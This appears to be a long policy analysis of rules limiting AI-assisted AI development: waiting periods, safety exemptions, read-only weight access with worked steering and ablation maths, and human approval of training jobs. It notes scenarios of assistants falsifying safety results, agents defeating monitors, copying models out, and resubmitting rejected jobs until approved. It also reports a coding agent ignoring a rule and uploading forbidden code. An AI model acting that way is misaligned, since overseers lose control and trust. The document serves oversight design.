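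Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the waits in the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI could speed up its own development. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Between the two, each extra day of waiting added slightly less than two days of delay. If that rate held, delaying ASI by a year would take a wait of about six months, two or three times as long as the one Amodei proposes. The results depend on a speculative model, but the reason for them is fairly simple, since research continues during a wait with the best AI already in use, which is only slightly behind.

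Amodei defends short waits by comparing them to the rods that absorb neutrons and keep a nuclear reaction from running away. He calls the wait "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". According to The Straits Times, he also argues that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

The argument for a 14-day wait is stronger than its critics allow, because the wait slows development more as models get faster. If each model needs 120 days to help produce its successor, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by 12%. If models later need only 14 days, the same wait doubles the cycle, and if they need two days, it makes the cycle eight times as long. Older assistants can keep working during the wait, so the real slowdown would be smaller, but they cannot get around the limit on the number of generations. If every model has to wait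 14 days before it helps with the next, there can be at most 26 generations a year. With a 60-day wait the maximum is six, with 90 days it is four, and with nine months it is four in three years.

A 14-day wait would still permit up to 26 generations a year, an alarming pace, so this argument justifies having a wait more than it justifies that length. It does explain why people who doubt that runaway progress is coming might accept a wait. As the AI Futures Project points out about its age limit, the rule has its largest effect if AI progress is very fast and imposes relatively little burden if progress is slow.

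Häggström writes that Amodei will not impose the longer wait, of 60 to 90 days, on Anthropic without guarantees that OpenAI and others will do the same. Mathur reports Amodei's view that leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If Gould and Bostock are right, by the time of superintelligence a company that had waited 60 days on its own would be about four months behind where it would otherwise have been. That could be its entire lead. The 14-day wait would set it back about five weeks.

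Häggström rejects the appeal to competitors because he thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do. Amodei thinks stopping is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. They disagree mainly about whether Anthropic's presence at the frontier reduces the danger, and changing the length of a waiting period would not resolve that.

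The AI Futures Project believes the United States has room to go slower. It estimates that American companies are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones, and that China would take about a year to catch up if American development halted. This is partly because Chinese developers learn from American models, so an American slowdown would slow them too.

A nine-month rule would also probably give the public each model before the company's researchers could use it to develop others. The AI Futures Project welcomes this because society would have more time to respond. A related post, *Beware delaying public deployment*, warns against delaying public release without also delaying development and internal use. Its example is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had by then kept from general release for four months. Under a 14-day rule, Anthropic could start using such a model to improve its successors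 more than three months before the public could use it.

### The newest model goes to safety teams first

Safety teams exempt from a waiting period receive a new model when people know least about it. For the first 14 days, Anthropic's capabilities researchers must use an older assistant, while their colleagues in alignment and security may use the new one. Anthropic first clears the model for internal use, which provides some protection, but how much depends on how thoroughly the company tests the model before clearing it.

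*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluation methods under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and that METR had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 for four weeks before its release, with three weeks of active work. A 14-day waiting period contains ten business days, so an outside evaluator who started on the first day would be about halfway through when the company's capabilities researchers received the model. The company's safety researchers might already have used it for a week. Amodei's 60 days would leave time for a full evaluation and several weeks to address its findings. Wang's 10 days would be too short for a full evaluation, although she wants the period to grow as models develop problems that take longer to find, such as those that appear when many agents work together.

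METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that internal use alone can create unacceptable risks of misuse or misalignment, and calls for evaluation to begin earlier in development. Safety research may be the most sensitive internal use, because an assistant with its own goals could falsify the results or train the next model to share those goals. The AI Futures Project claims, among other benefits, that its age limit delays the point at which AI systems can do this. An exemption that lets the newest model do alignment work on its successor removes that benefit.

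There are good reasons to accept part of the risk. Safety researchers are more likely than product engineers to notice that an assistant is behaving strangely, and real work may reveal faults that a test would miss. Researchers also need strong tools, and a nine-month-old model might be poor at examining a new one.

Much of the conflict disappears if the exemption distinguishes between kinds of safety work. Testing the new model requires access to it. Using it to monitor other models or find security holes is riskier, but people can often check the results, for example by confirming that a reported hole exists. Using it to train a successor to be honest is the most dangerous, because a subtle mistake could pass into every later model. That work could wait until the assistant has completed the full waiting period.

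The delay might do little harm to safety research. In the study by Chen and colleagues, a version of Opus 4.8 aligned by the weaker Sonnet 5 came within seven points of the one Anthropic released. This is one experiment, and the two models were close in ability, but it suggests that a slightly older assistant can do useful alignment work on a newer model. With a 14-day wait, the older assistant would usually be only one model behind.

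To check compliance with any of these rules, an auditor needs the date from which the waiting period or age is counted, a record of everyone who used the new model, and a way to sort those uses into permitted and forbidden ones. Wang's rule requires the least sorting, because it forbids everything except testing. The other versions require the auditor to separate AI research from other work, which the AI Futures Project considers feasible with some practice. A safety exemption also requires separating safety work from capabilities work, which is harder.

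Under Anthropic's commitment, the company makes that distinction itself. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary by a writer who uses coding agents every day, compares the commitment to a file of instructions for a coding agent. One of the writer's agents ignored a rule written in capital letters and twice uploaded code it was supposed to leave alone. The writer now relies on programs that block forbidden actions and treats written rules as requests.

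Anthropic could apply the same lesson by giving only named safety staff access to a new model during the wait and showing the access records to outsiders. It has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are meant to have access similar to that of employees, and they could compare those records with the dates of the wait. They would still need to read the work to judge whether an authorised safety researcher had asked the new model for help with a capabilities problem.

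## Read-only access to weights, and what counts as changing them

Under a read-only rule, the assistant may examine the target model's weights and activations but may not change the weights. In the lying experiment, the assistant could search the small model for signs that it represents its own false answers as false, but could not fine-tune it to stop lying. The rule is harder to write than it sounds. Computers already separate permission to read a file from permission to write to it, but researchers can change a model's behaviour a great deal without touching its weight file, and several of the methods that do this are standard tools of safety research.

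### Why interpretability needs more than reading

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour by what happens inside it. Activations show what the model computes on a particular input. To find out how the small model represents honesty, the assistant might run it on 500 prompts where it tells the truth and 500 where it lies, record the activations at one layer, and subtract the average for lies from the average for truths. The resulting direction, called the difference in means, points from typical lying activations towards typical honest ones. The weights, which are the same for every input, show which parts of the model can write to that direction or read from it.

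These observations can mislead. If every lie in the sample came from a sales pitch, the direction might track sales talk rather than lying. To learn whether the model uses the direction to produce its answers, researchers change the activations during a run and see whether the answers change. A read-only rule that forbade such interventions would limit the assistant to finding correlations.

A rule that protects only the original weight file forbids very little. An assistant that can read weights can copy them, edit the copy and run it without writing to the original. The rule therefore has to control what the assistant may save and where it may send it. A developer could also deny the assistant access to the weights and give it an interface that returns activations on request. The assistant could then not study the weights directly, but most of the work described below needs only activations.

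### Four ways to change what a model does

A language model passes a list of numbers, called the residual stream, through its layers. Each layer reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back. Real streams contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose one layer multiplies its input *x* by a matrix *W* with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The input *x* = (1, 1) gives the activation *h* = (2, 1). Suppose also that the direction *r* = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, represents positive sentiment. The sentiment score for this input is *r*·*h* = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.

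Steering adds a fixed vector *v* to the activation, with a strength *α*:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

Most layers can be written as *h* = *Wx* + *b*, where the bias *b* is a list of constants that the layer adds to every output. Steering therefore gives *h*′ = *Wx* + (*b* + *αv*), the same result as adding *αv* to the bias. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to treat steering as a weight update that changes only the bias.

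With *v* = *r* and *α* = −2, the example activation becomes (0.8, −0.6) and its sentiment score falls to zero. But steering shifts every input's activation by the same amount. The input (3, −1) produces the activation (2, −1), which has a sentiment score of only 0.4. Steering changes this activation to (0.8, −2.6), with a score of −1.6, so a mildly positive text now gets a strongly negative score.

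Directional ablation avoids this by removing exactly as much of *r* as each activation contains:

*h*′ = *h* − *r*(*r*·*h*)

For *h* = (2, 1), the sentiment score is 2, so ablation subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). For (2, −1), it subtracts 0.4 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (1.76, −1.32). Both results have a sentiment score of zero.

Editing the weights gives the same activations. The matrix *I* − *rr*ᵀ, where *I* is the identity matrix, has rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36). Multiplying *W* on the left by this matrix gives *W*′, with rows (0.64, 0.16) and (−0.48, −0.12). For the input *x* = (1, 1), *W*′ gives 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8 and −0.48 − 0.12 = −0.6, the same activation as before. For the input (3, −1), it gives (1.76, −1.32), which is also the same as before.

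In a real model, the matrices that write to the stream are the one that turns words into activations and usually two more in each layer. The stream is the sum of what they write, so removing *r* from every contribution removes it from the total. Replacing each matrix *W* with (*I* − *rr*ᵀ)*W*, and treating any biases the same way, therefore has the same effect as ablating *r* at every point during the run.

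Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, work out which kinds of steering can be built into the weights in this way. They consider methods that score an activation for a concept and then push it in the direction that raises or lowers the score fastest. The push can be folded exactly into a layer's weights and bias only if the score is a polynomial of degree two or less. Ablation meets this condition because it follows from the score (*r*·*h*)² with a strength of −½. The result is an ordinary model file that runs without special code. Steering based on more complicated scores has to be recalculated for every word the model generates.

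Patching takes an activation from one run and inserts it into another:

*h*′(input B) = *h*(input A)

If a researcher takes an activation from a run on "The food was wonderful" and patches it into a run on "The food was terrible", and the model then writes a glowing review, the patched layer probably carries the sentiment. A worked example in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) uses patching to find out what a round of fine-tuning did. The fine-tuned model recommended urgent care in 10.8% of cases, down from 29.0%. Patching at layer 22 raised the rate to 22.6%, reversing about two-thirds of the drop, which suggests that much of the change took place there.

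In general, no fixed weight edit can reproduce patching, because the inserted value comes from a different input. A researcher who always inserted the same activation *c* could do so by setting the layer's weight matrix to zero and its bias to *c*, but the layer would then output *c* for every word of every text, which would wreck the model. Researchers usually patch one word position at a time and choose a new source activation for each comparison.

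Adapters, the small add-on matrices that LoRA trains, add a term to the layer's output:

*h*′ = *Wx* + *BAx*

The file that holds *W* keeps the same hash, but the model behaves as if its weights were *W* + *BA*. The ablation in the toy model can also be written as an adapter. Since (*I* − *rr*ᵀ)*W* = *W* − *r*(*r*ᵀ*W*), setting *B* = −*r* and *A* = *r*ᵀ*W* = (0.6, 1.4) has the same effect. For *x* = (1, 1), *Ax* is 2 and *BAx* is (−1.2, −1.6). Adding this to *Wx* = (2, 1) gives (0.8, −0.6), as before.

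The same change to a model can thus exist as a few lines of code that run during inference, an edited weight file, or a separate adapter file. A rule that forbids only one of these forms will mostly affect how people store the change.

### How closely steering matches training

The toy model shows that some interventions are identical to weight edits. Experiments are needed to find out whether steering can achieve the same results as fine-tuning. The answer determines how much safety research a read-only rule would allow and how much capabilities work it would fail to prevent.

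Xu and colleagues compared steering vectors, LoRA adapters and direct edits to one layer's weights in two models, Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Their tasks included shifting the model's answers on a test of psychopathic traits and on questions about seeking power. At each strength of intervention, they measured how strongly the model preferred answers showing the trait and how likely it was to give a coherent, relevant answer. All three methods produced curves of much the same shape. Preference rose linearly, then levelled off, while coherence was highest with almost no intervention and declined as the strength grew. On this evidence, a weight edit is no gentler or more thorough than a steering vector of equal strength.

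*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested how well steering works when a training program chooses the intervention. The researchers placed a small steering module after every layer of four models with one to eight billion weights, and trained only those modules on six benchmarks of common-sense questions, mathematics and long nested lists. The modules had at most 0.04% as many adjustable numbers as the models had weights. On average, the steered models came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning. The simplest version, a plain steering vector at each layer, fell 1.7 to 4.7 percentage points short.

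Their mathematics explains why the two are so close for small changes: nudging the activations and nudging the weights move a layer's output in nearly the same way. A layer adds its result *F*(*x*) to the stream *x*. Fine-tuning the layer changes only *F*(*x*), whereas steering after the layer acts on the sum *x* + *F*(*x*) and cannot treat the two parts separately, so the match is incomplete. Training the steering and the weights together, while forcing them to act in different directions, improved accuracy by up to 3.8% over either alone. Adila and colleagues warn that the equivalence may fail for large changes.

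Trained steering can also raise capability scores. Adila and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train steering modules on school mathematics problems, without changing any weight in the model's original file. The model, which has 1.5 billion weights, went from 10.2% correct to 84.3%, compared with 81.5% for a LoRA adapter. Much of the gain may have come from learning to present answers in the expected form, because the starting score is very low for a model built to reason.

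Other groups have trained steering vectors alone in the same way. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), the model attempts a problem several times and is rewarded for each correct final answer. The same procedure could train all the weights, a LoRA adapter or only the steering vectors. *Label-free steering* (2026) trains bias vectors for text, image and audio problems without labels. An assistant could run something like this on a model without needing answers written by people.

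*Steer2Edit* (2026) also converts steering vectors into edits to individual components of a model, and tests this on safety, truthfulness and shorter reasoning. A safety team under a read-only rule could therefore let its assistant find an honesty vector and leave people to decide whether to build it into the model. A capabilities team could do the same with a vector for mathematics. A read-only exemption becomes more useful to both teams as steering becomes a better substitute for fine-tuning.

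### Three definitions of "modifying" a model

A rule against changing the target model has to define what counts as a change. The definition could depend on the stored file, the model's behaviour, or whether the change lasts and could reach a deployed or successor model. The table applies each definition to the four operations, and to a saved weight edit and a trained steering vector.

| Operation | The stored file changes | The behaviour changes | The change lasts and could be passed on |
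|---|---|---|---|
| Steering during one run | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Ablation during one run | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Ablation saved as new weights | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Patching | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Adapter kept in a separate file | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Steering vector found by gradient descent and kept | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |

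The file definition is the easiest to check, because an auditor only has to compare weight hashes. But it allows adapters, which can change a model's behaviour almost as thoroughly as full fine-tuning, and steering vectors that a program has trained for days. It also forbids harmless actions, such as saving the same weights in another file format or storing an ablated copy overnight to examine again the next day.

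The behaviour definition forbids every operation in the table. Steering, ablation and patching are meant to change what a model does, so banning changes in behaviour would ban the experiments that show how the behaviour arises. Read literally, the definition also covers a new system prompt. Yet it can miss an edit to the weights that makes the model behave differently only when a rare phrase appears, because a test without that phrase would not detect the change.

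Anyone who adopts the behaviour definition also has to measure the difference and choose a limit. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, propose two measurements. One scores both versions on four broad cognitive abilities and adds up the differences. The other, called CAPA, gives both versions the same multiple-choice questions and compares the probabilities they assign to each option. It then corrects for chance:

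*κ* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two versions agree 90% of the time and unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree 60% of the time, *κ* is 0.75. A *κ* of 1 means the versions behave identically on the test. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer to use the ability scores to decide whether a model is new, and leave the limit to policymakers.

That preference suits their purpose but would cause trouble in a safety exemption. A fine-tune that stopped the small model from lying might leave its abilities untouched and so count as no change. CAPA could detect the difference, but only if some of the questions tempted the model to lie. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding a profile of the model's tendencies to the profile of its abilities, which would help, though they leave the details to later work.

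The persistence definition most closely fits the purpose of the restriction, which is to stop AI systems from improving the models that come after them. It lets an assistant steer, ablate and patch freely, as long as nothing that could change a model is kept afterward. It also treats an adapter like a weight edit that has the same effect.

Its weakness is the word "could". For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 activations at each, one steering vector per layer comes to 131,072 numbers, or about 260 kilobytes at two bytes each, whereas eight billion weights take up 16 gigabytes. A limit on outgoing file size would stop the assistant from copying out the model but would let the vectors through. Even if the team deleted the vectors, the assistant's report might list the prompts it had used, and anyone with the model could rebuild a difference-in-means vector from them in minutes.

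The definition therefore has to list the objects that the assistant must not take out of the experiment. A workable list would include weights, adapters, biases and any other numbers that someone could load into a model's computation, however the assistant produced them. It would leave out graphs, measurements and written conclusions, even though people may act on them. It would also leave out the assistant's own notes, since they reach the assistant only as input text. Pacchiardi and colleagues similarly regard a chatbot's underlying model as unchanged when the chatbot remembers facts about a user.

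A rule that also limits AI-run training should count using gradient descent to find a steering vector as training, even though no weight file changes. The search uses the same update rule as any other training, *w* − *ηg*, and because a steering vector is equivalent to a bias, the search in effect trains the model's biases. Under the persistence definition, an assistant could run the search for a week and break the rule only if it kept the result. A difference in means involves no search and can mostly only strengthen or weaken something the model already represents, whereas an optimised vector can be fitted to any score, including a mathematics benchmark.

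### What existing law counts as a modification

Legislators have also had to define what counts as changing a model, because they want to establish who is responsible for it afterward. Someone drafting a read-only rule could borrow from their definitions.

Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, must document how the models were trained, among other duties. In July 2025, the European Commission (2025) published guidelines on who counts as a provider. According to *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission presumes such an effect when the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. If the company cannot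 find out or estimate the original's training computation, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others.

These limits are far above the compute used in most safety research. The fine-tuning run in the first section used about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, and it would have to be nearly three million times larger to reach even the lower limit. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers are meant to become providers only in exceptional circumstances. When they do, their duties cover only the modification, unless the model poses systemic risk. In that case, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, they take on the full set of systemic-risk duties.

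The test is a poor fit for a safety exemption, partly because the amount of computation used to change a model is a poor guide to how much its behavior changes. Ablating a direction in every layer takes a few seconds of arithmetic and can change how a model answers thousands of questions. The test also applies only to outsiders. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's summary, explains that the guidelines treat the original developer's own fine-tuning as part of the same model's life, never as a new model. Under that definition, an AI company could have its assistant fine-tune its flagship model every night for a year without producing a successor. The computation would still count toward the model's total training compute, which the Commission expects providers to track throughout the model's life.

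Pacchiardi and colleagues class fine-tuning, unlearning, pruning (removing parts of a model) and storing weights at lower precision as alterations of the model. They say that better prompts, tools and "model steering from activations" do not directly modify it. That division is sensible for steering as researchers usually do it, but with Zhu and Khalili's folding method the same computation can fall into either category. A company could change a model's behaviour with an activation hook (code that intervenes while the model runs) and report no modification, but if it built the identical change into the weights to make the model cheaper to serve, it would have altered the model.

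A definition based on a model's parts avoids some of this. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents, and found that most official definitions derive from a few OECD texts. They propose that an AI model consists of its trained parameters and the architecture needed to run them. This excludes prompts, retrieved documents and activations, but includes LoRA adapters, even when the original weights are frozen. They don't list steering vectors, but by their test, a vector trained by gradient descent and installed in a product would probably count as part of the model. A difference-in-means vector is harder to place because it is computed from data without training.

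The AI Act has a separate concept, "substantial modification", for high-risk AI systems, such as some medical or hiring software. Article 3(23) defines it as a change made after the system reaches the market that the provider did not foresee in its original assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. The article sets no numerical limit. In the urgent-care example, *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* treats the fall from 29.0% to 10.8% as evidence for a legal decision that someone else has to make. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) applies the article to agents that keep learning after release. It finds that updating weights on users' data changes a system in ways the original assessment never covered, and that agents that build up lasting memories or discover new ways to use tools are also hard to fit into the framework.

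A safety exemption could borrow a rule from Article 3(23), under which changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance do not count as substantial. A safety team could register its planned interventions before an assistant began work, and an auditor would only have to examine unregistered ones. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet predict how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, so the team would have to register the procedure and could not guarantee its outcome.

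The American drafts are shorter and leave more to regulators. Dean W. Ball, an AI policy writer, published a model bill called the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*. Under it, anyone who "fine-tunes or otherwise substantially modifies the weights or other parameters" of an existing model would count as a developer. The words "other parameters" would cover adapters and, on a natural reading, a trained bias or steering vector. The bill does not define "substantially" but would let the Federal Trade Commission do so. It would also require the largest developers to explain how they decide when a model has changed enough to need fresh testing. It classes unauthorised access to unreleased weights as a critical safety incident, alongside unauthorised modification and theft. The bill would not make it illegal for an assistant to read weights without permission, but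 the largest developers would have to publish procedures for monitoring and responding to such incidents.

The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill also bars modifying the largest systems. Whether "modifying" includes steering matters far more in that bill than in Ball's draft, where the consequence is mostly paperwork. If it does, interpretability researchers could observe a flagship model but not test their explanations of what they saw; otherwise, a company could keep training steering vectors for that model throughout the pause.

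## Human approval of weight changes and training jobs

A read-only rule stops the lying experiment before any training, while an approval rule allows it if a person agrees to the change. The agent writes and submits the training code and examples, and the job starts only after someone approves it. How much protection this gives depends on what the reviewer sees, how much time they have, and whether a refusal keeps the job from running.

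### What the signer receives

A complete request for the lying experiment would have five parts.

| Part | In the lying experiment | What the signer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The fine-tuning program | Whether it matches the plan, and what has changed since the last approved version |
| Data | 5,000 examples of honest answers | A sample, read by eye |
| Purpose | To find out whether training reduces lying | Whether the planned measurement could answer that question |
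| Compute | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | The arithmetic, from the size of the model and the data |
| Fate of the trained model | Kept for a month on a research server, then deleted | Who can load it, and whether it may help to build anything else |

The data is the hardest part to check. At ten seconds an example, reading all 5,000 would take almost 14 hours. Clymer and colleagues warn that AI agents could generate large volumes of training data with dangerous knowledge or goals embedded in it. If 50 of the 5,000 examples are harmful, a signer who spends 20 minutes reading 120 at random has a 70% chance of seeing at least one, and would still have to recognise it. If only ten are harmful, the chance falls to 21%.

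The job that runs must also be the one the person approved. The program that assigns work to a company's chips can hash the job's code, data and settings, and refuse to start any job without a signature for that exact hash.

An assistant can change a model's weights without a training job, for example by saving an ablated copy in seconds. So the rule should also require human approval when someone wants to keep weights, or any other numbers that a model could load, after an experiment ends. Far fewer models would need this second approval than the first. In the study by Chen and colleagues, agents trained roughly 150 models for each failure, and a company would have reason to keep only the best. One careful review at the end could do more good than 150 quick ones at the start, although it would come too late to stop an agent that used the chips for something else.

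The researcher who supervises the agent understands the request best but also wants the result, while a colleague from another team has less at stake but needs longer to understand the request. It makes sense to require both signatures for anything that leaves the experiment. The supervisor would take responsibility for the work, and the colleague would decide whether it may go ahead.

A refusal should stop the job and leave a written reason. It should also stay attached to the request when the agent resubmits it. Otherwise, an agent with unlimited resubmissions can keep changing the request until a signer approves it, perhaps by adding caveats, as the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues did. Cosmetic changes are easier to spot if the same signer sees every earlier version.

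### What makes an approval meaningful

Clymer and colleagues do not define meaningful approval, but they propose four safeguards for companies whose AI agents do much of the research. Each safeguard supports a different part of the approval step.

1. Developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of their systems' development, which sets the standard for the signer.
2. Developers should have robust tools to detect agents that seriously misuse compute. These catch jobs that bypass the signer, such as an agent using chips meant for an experiment to study how to defeat its monitors. The response plan should restrict the agent's access and, if necessary, shut it down.
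3. Developers should quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research. This covers an approved job that turns out to produce something dangerous.
4. Developers should have security strong enough to stop people or AI systems from stealing their critical software. An agent that copied a model to outside machines could train it there without asking anyone.

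Companies should have the first two in place by the time agents automate most internal research. They should have the other two in place by the time agents could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with little computing power and help from only a handful of people with generic technical skills. Clymer and colleagues intend these two thresholds as aids to communication, not as automatic triggers for action. They estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare.

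In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) try to enforce the standard of understanding. They consider approval without comprehension meaningless, and point out that a common measure of automation doesn't require comprehension. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development, meaning that Claude does most of a task while a person supervises, corrects and approves the outputs. The person could do all of that without being able to explain the result.

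Under their proposal, independent auditors embedded in a company would choose a piece of work and question the people responsible for it at short notice, for perhaps 90 minutes. Those people could use AI tools to find and display their work but not to answer questions. They would have to explain the design, the code and the process in depth, and show reasonable familiarity with the results. They would not have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since researchers often can't. Auditors would judge them on what they understood when they approved the work, so studying the night before should not help.

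If they failed, the company would have to pause the release of any system that depended on the work, including internal releases, until they fixed the problem. Failing to hold the meeting in time would also trigger a pause, and an appeal would not lift it. After repeated failures, the team would lose its authority to release anything.

No company has tried this yet, and qualified auditors are scarce. The audits would also test only whether people understand the work, so a researcher could submit a capabilities project as safety research and still pass by explaining it well.

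### The gap between the oversight needed and the oversight given

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. When approval fails to keep up, the problem can be described as an oversight gap, which is the difference between how much oversight the process needs and how much people achieve. The paper treats a company's capacity for oversight, meaning its expertise, staff and tools, as a separate quantity, because a company with plenty of capacity may choose not to use it.

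Suppose agents submit 1,000 jobs a day and each needs 20 minutes of review, for a total of 333 hours. Ten full-time reviewers supply 80 hours a day, leaving a gap of 253. They can review 240 jobs properly and leave 760 unread, or spend less than five minutes on each job. Chan and colleagues do not reduce oversight to hours, and they track changes in the need for it instead of its absolute level, because companies and governments disagree about how much is enough. But for an approval desk, hours are a reasonable first estimate.

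Automation can narrow or widen the gap. AI agents leave detailed logs, which makes their work easier to audit than a person's, and they can take over routine tasks so that researchers have more time to review. But agents also produce far more work to check, and researchers who no longer write code may lose the knowledge they need to find mistakes in it. Chan and colleagues note that researchers may use the time they save to advance capabilities, which would increase the need for oversight.

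Four of their 14 proposed metrics bear directly on approval:

- A short survey, built into the sign-off for a training run, would ask whether people adopted an AI system's recommendation without significant changes.
- Time-tracking software would show how long researchers spend reviewing AI output.
- Retrospective checks on a random selection of outputs would record which ones had defects, what kind of review each had received, and when someone found the problem.
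- A permission list would state which actions, such as starting a training run, AI systems may take with which level of human approval.

Chan and colleagues warn that a permission list can differ from practice because people may grant exceptions easily or approve requests without much thought. Comparing the list with the time records would expose some of this. If the list requires a human to review every job and the records show 15 seconds for each, the jobs are being signed off with little review. An outside inspector could do the same with the approval log, and should also be suspicious of an approver who has refused nothing in six months.

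A company cannot tell from the metrics when to stop. Many of the metrics also lag behind events, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, so a rise in defects would appear only after people had relied on the faulty work.

### How many reviewers each unit of approval needs

Reviewing 1,000 jobs a day takes 333 hours, or about 42 people working eight hours each. Anthropic has reported 30,000 agents. If each submitted one job a day, the reviews would take 10,000 hours and about 1,250 people. People can't review carefully for eight hours straight, so at four hours of review a day the staffing doubles to about 83 and 2,500 people.

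One job a day could also be far too low. The agents in the ten-failure study each trained a model about 15 times a day. If 30,000 agents worked at that rate, it would take 18,750 people to approve every job. This is an extreme case because most agents in a company do other things, but safety research that depends on trial and error comes closest to it.

Reviewing jobs is more manageable when every researcher shares the work. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. If each agent-workday produced one job, each researcher would need to spend about an hour a day on reviews.

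A company can also approve larger units, such as projects or monthly team budgets. The table assumes that a project contains 150 jobs and gets three hours of review, and that a monthly budget covers 20 jobs per working day and gets four hours.

| Unit of approval | Review time per job | Reviewers for 1,000 jobs a day | Reviewers for 30,000 jobs a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each job | 20 minutes | 42 | 1,250 |
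| Each project | 72 seconds | 2.5 | 75 |
| Each team's monthly compute budget | 34 seconds | 1.2 | 36 |

Only job-by-job approval lets the signer see the exact code and data. When there are many jobs, it either stops the research or becomes a formality. It suits jobs that are few and important, such as training a large model or keeping a modified one.

A person approves a project before most of its jobs exist. Agents may also drift from their original idea, as they did in the ten-failure study, so approval of a specific method could soon be out of date. The approval should instead set limits that apply to any method. It could specify which models the agent may train, which data sources it may use, the maximum job size, the total number of jobs and what happens to the resulting models. A program could then start each job that stays within those limits and send the others to a person.

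A compute budget is the easiest form of approval to administer, but it gives the signer the least information. With 10¹⁸ FLOP, a team could run the lying experiment's fine-tuning job 83 times, or run the same program 83 times to improve the small model's mathematics. A budget works better as one of the limits in a project approval than as a substitute for one.

The three can be combined. Suppose that 1,000 jobs a day belong to about seven projects, and each project gets a three-hour review. Reviewers also spend an hour on each of the 20 jobs that fall outside the limits or produce a model worth keeping, and 20 minutes on each of 50 other jobs chosen at random. That takes about 58 hours a day, or about seven reviewers, compared with 42 if people had to approve every job. The team studying lying would wait for one approval at the start and another at the end, and its agent could work through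 the weekend.

Random checks are useful for finding common problems but can easily miss rare ones. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If one job in 1,000 has a hidden problem, the same confidence takes about 4,600 checks, so the exceptions need their own review.

### What happens to reviewers when the volume rises

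The best evidence on review under pressure comes from ordinary software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's output with AI. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before the company adopts them.

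By April 2026 the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load had doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many as before without comment.

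Among code changes by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were as likely as others to get a human review, received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to pass. The company kept up by letting more changes skip human review.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. The researchers say these measures are coarse and miss slow damage, and the data come from one company with unusually generous access to AI tools. The result may also not apply well to training jobs, because faulty software often breaks in a way that someone notices, while a model that has learned to recognise an honesty test scores well and gives nobody a reason to undo the training.

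Bodkin and colleagues found a similar decline in open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and June 2026, human comments per thousand lines of code fell to 36% of their earlier rate on changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% on other changes. Part of the fall may be because each change contained more code. Accounts that submitted hundreds of changes a quarter with automated tools got the least attention. People reviewed fewer than 30% of these accounts' changes by one count and about 40% by another.

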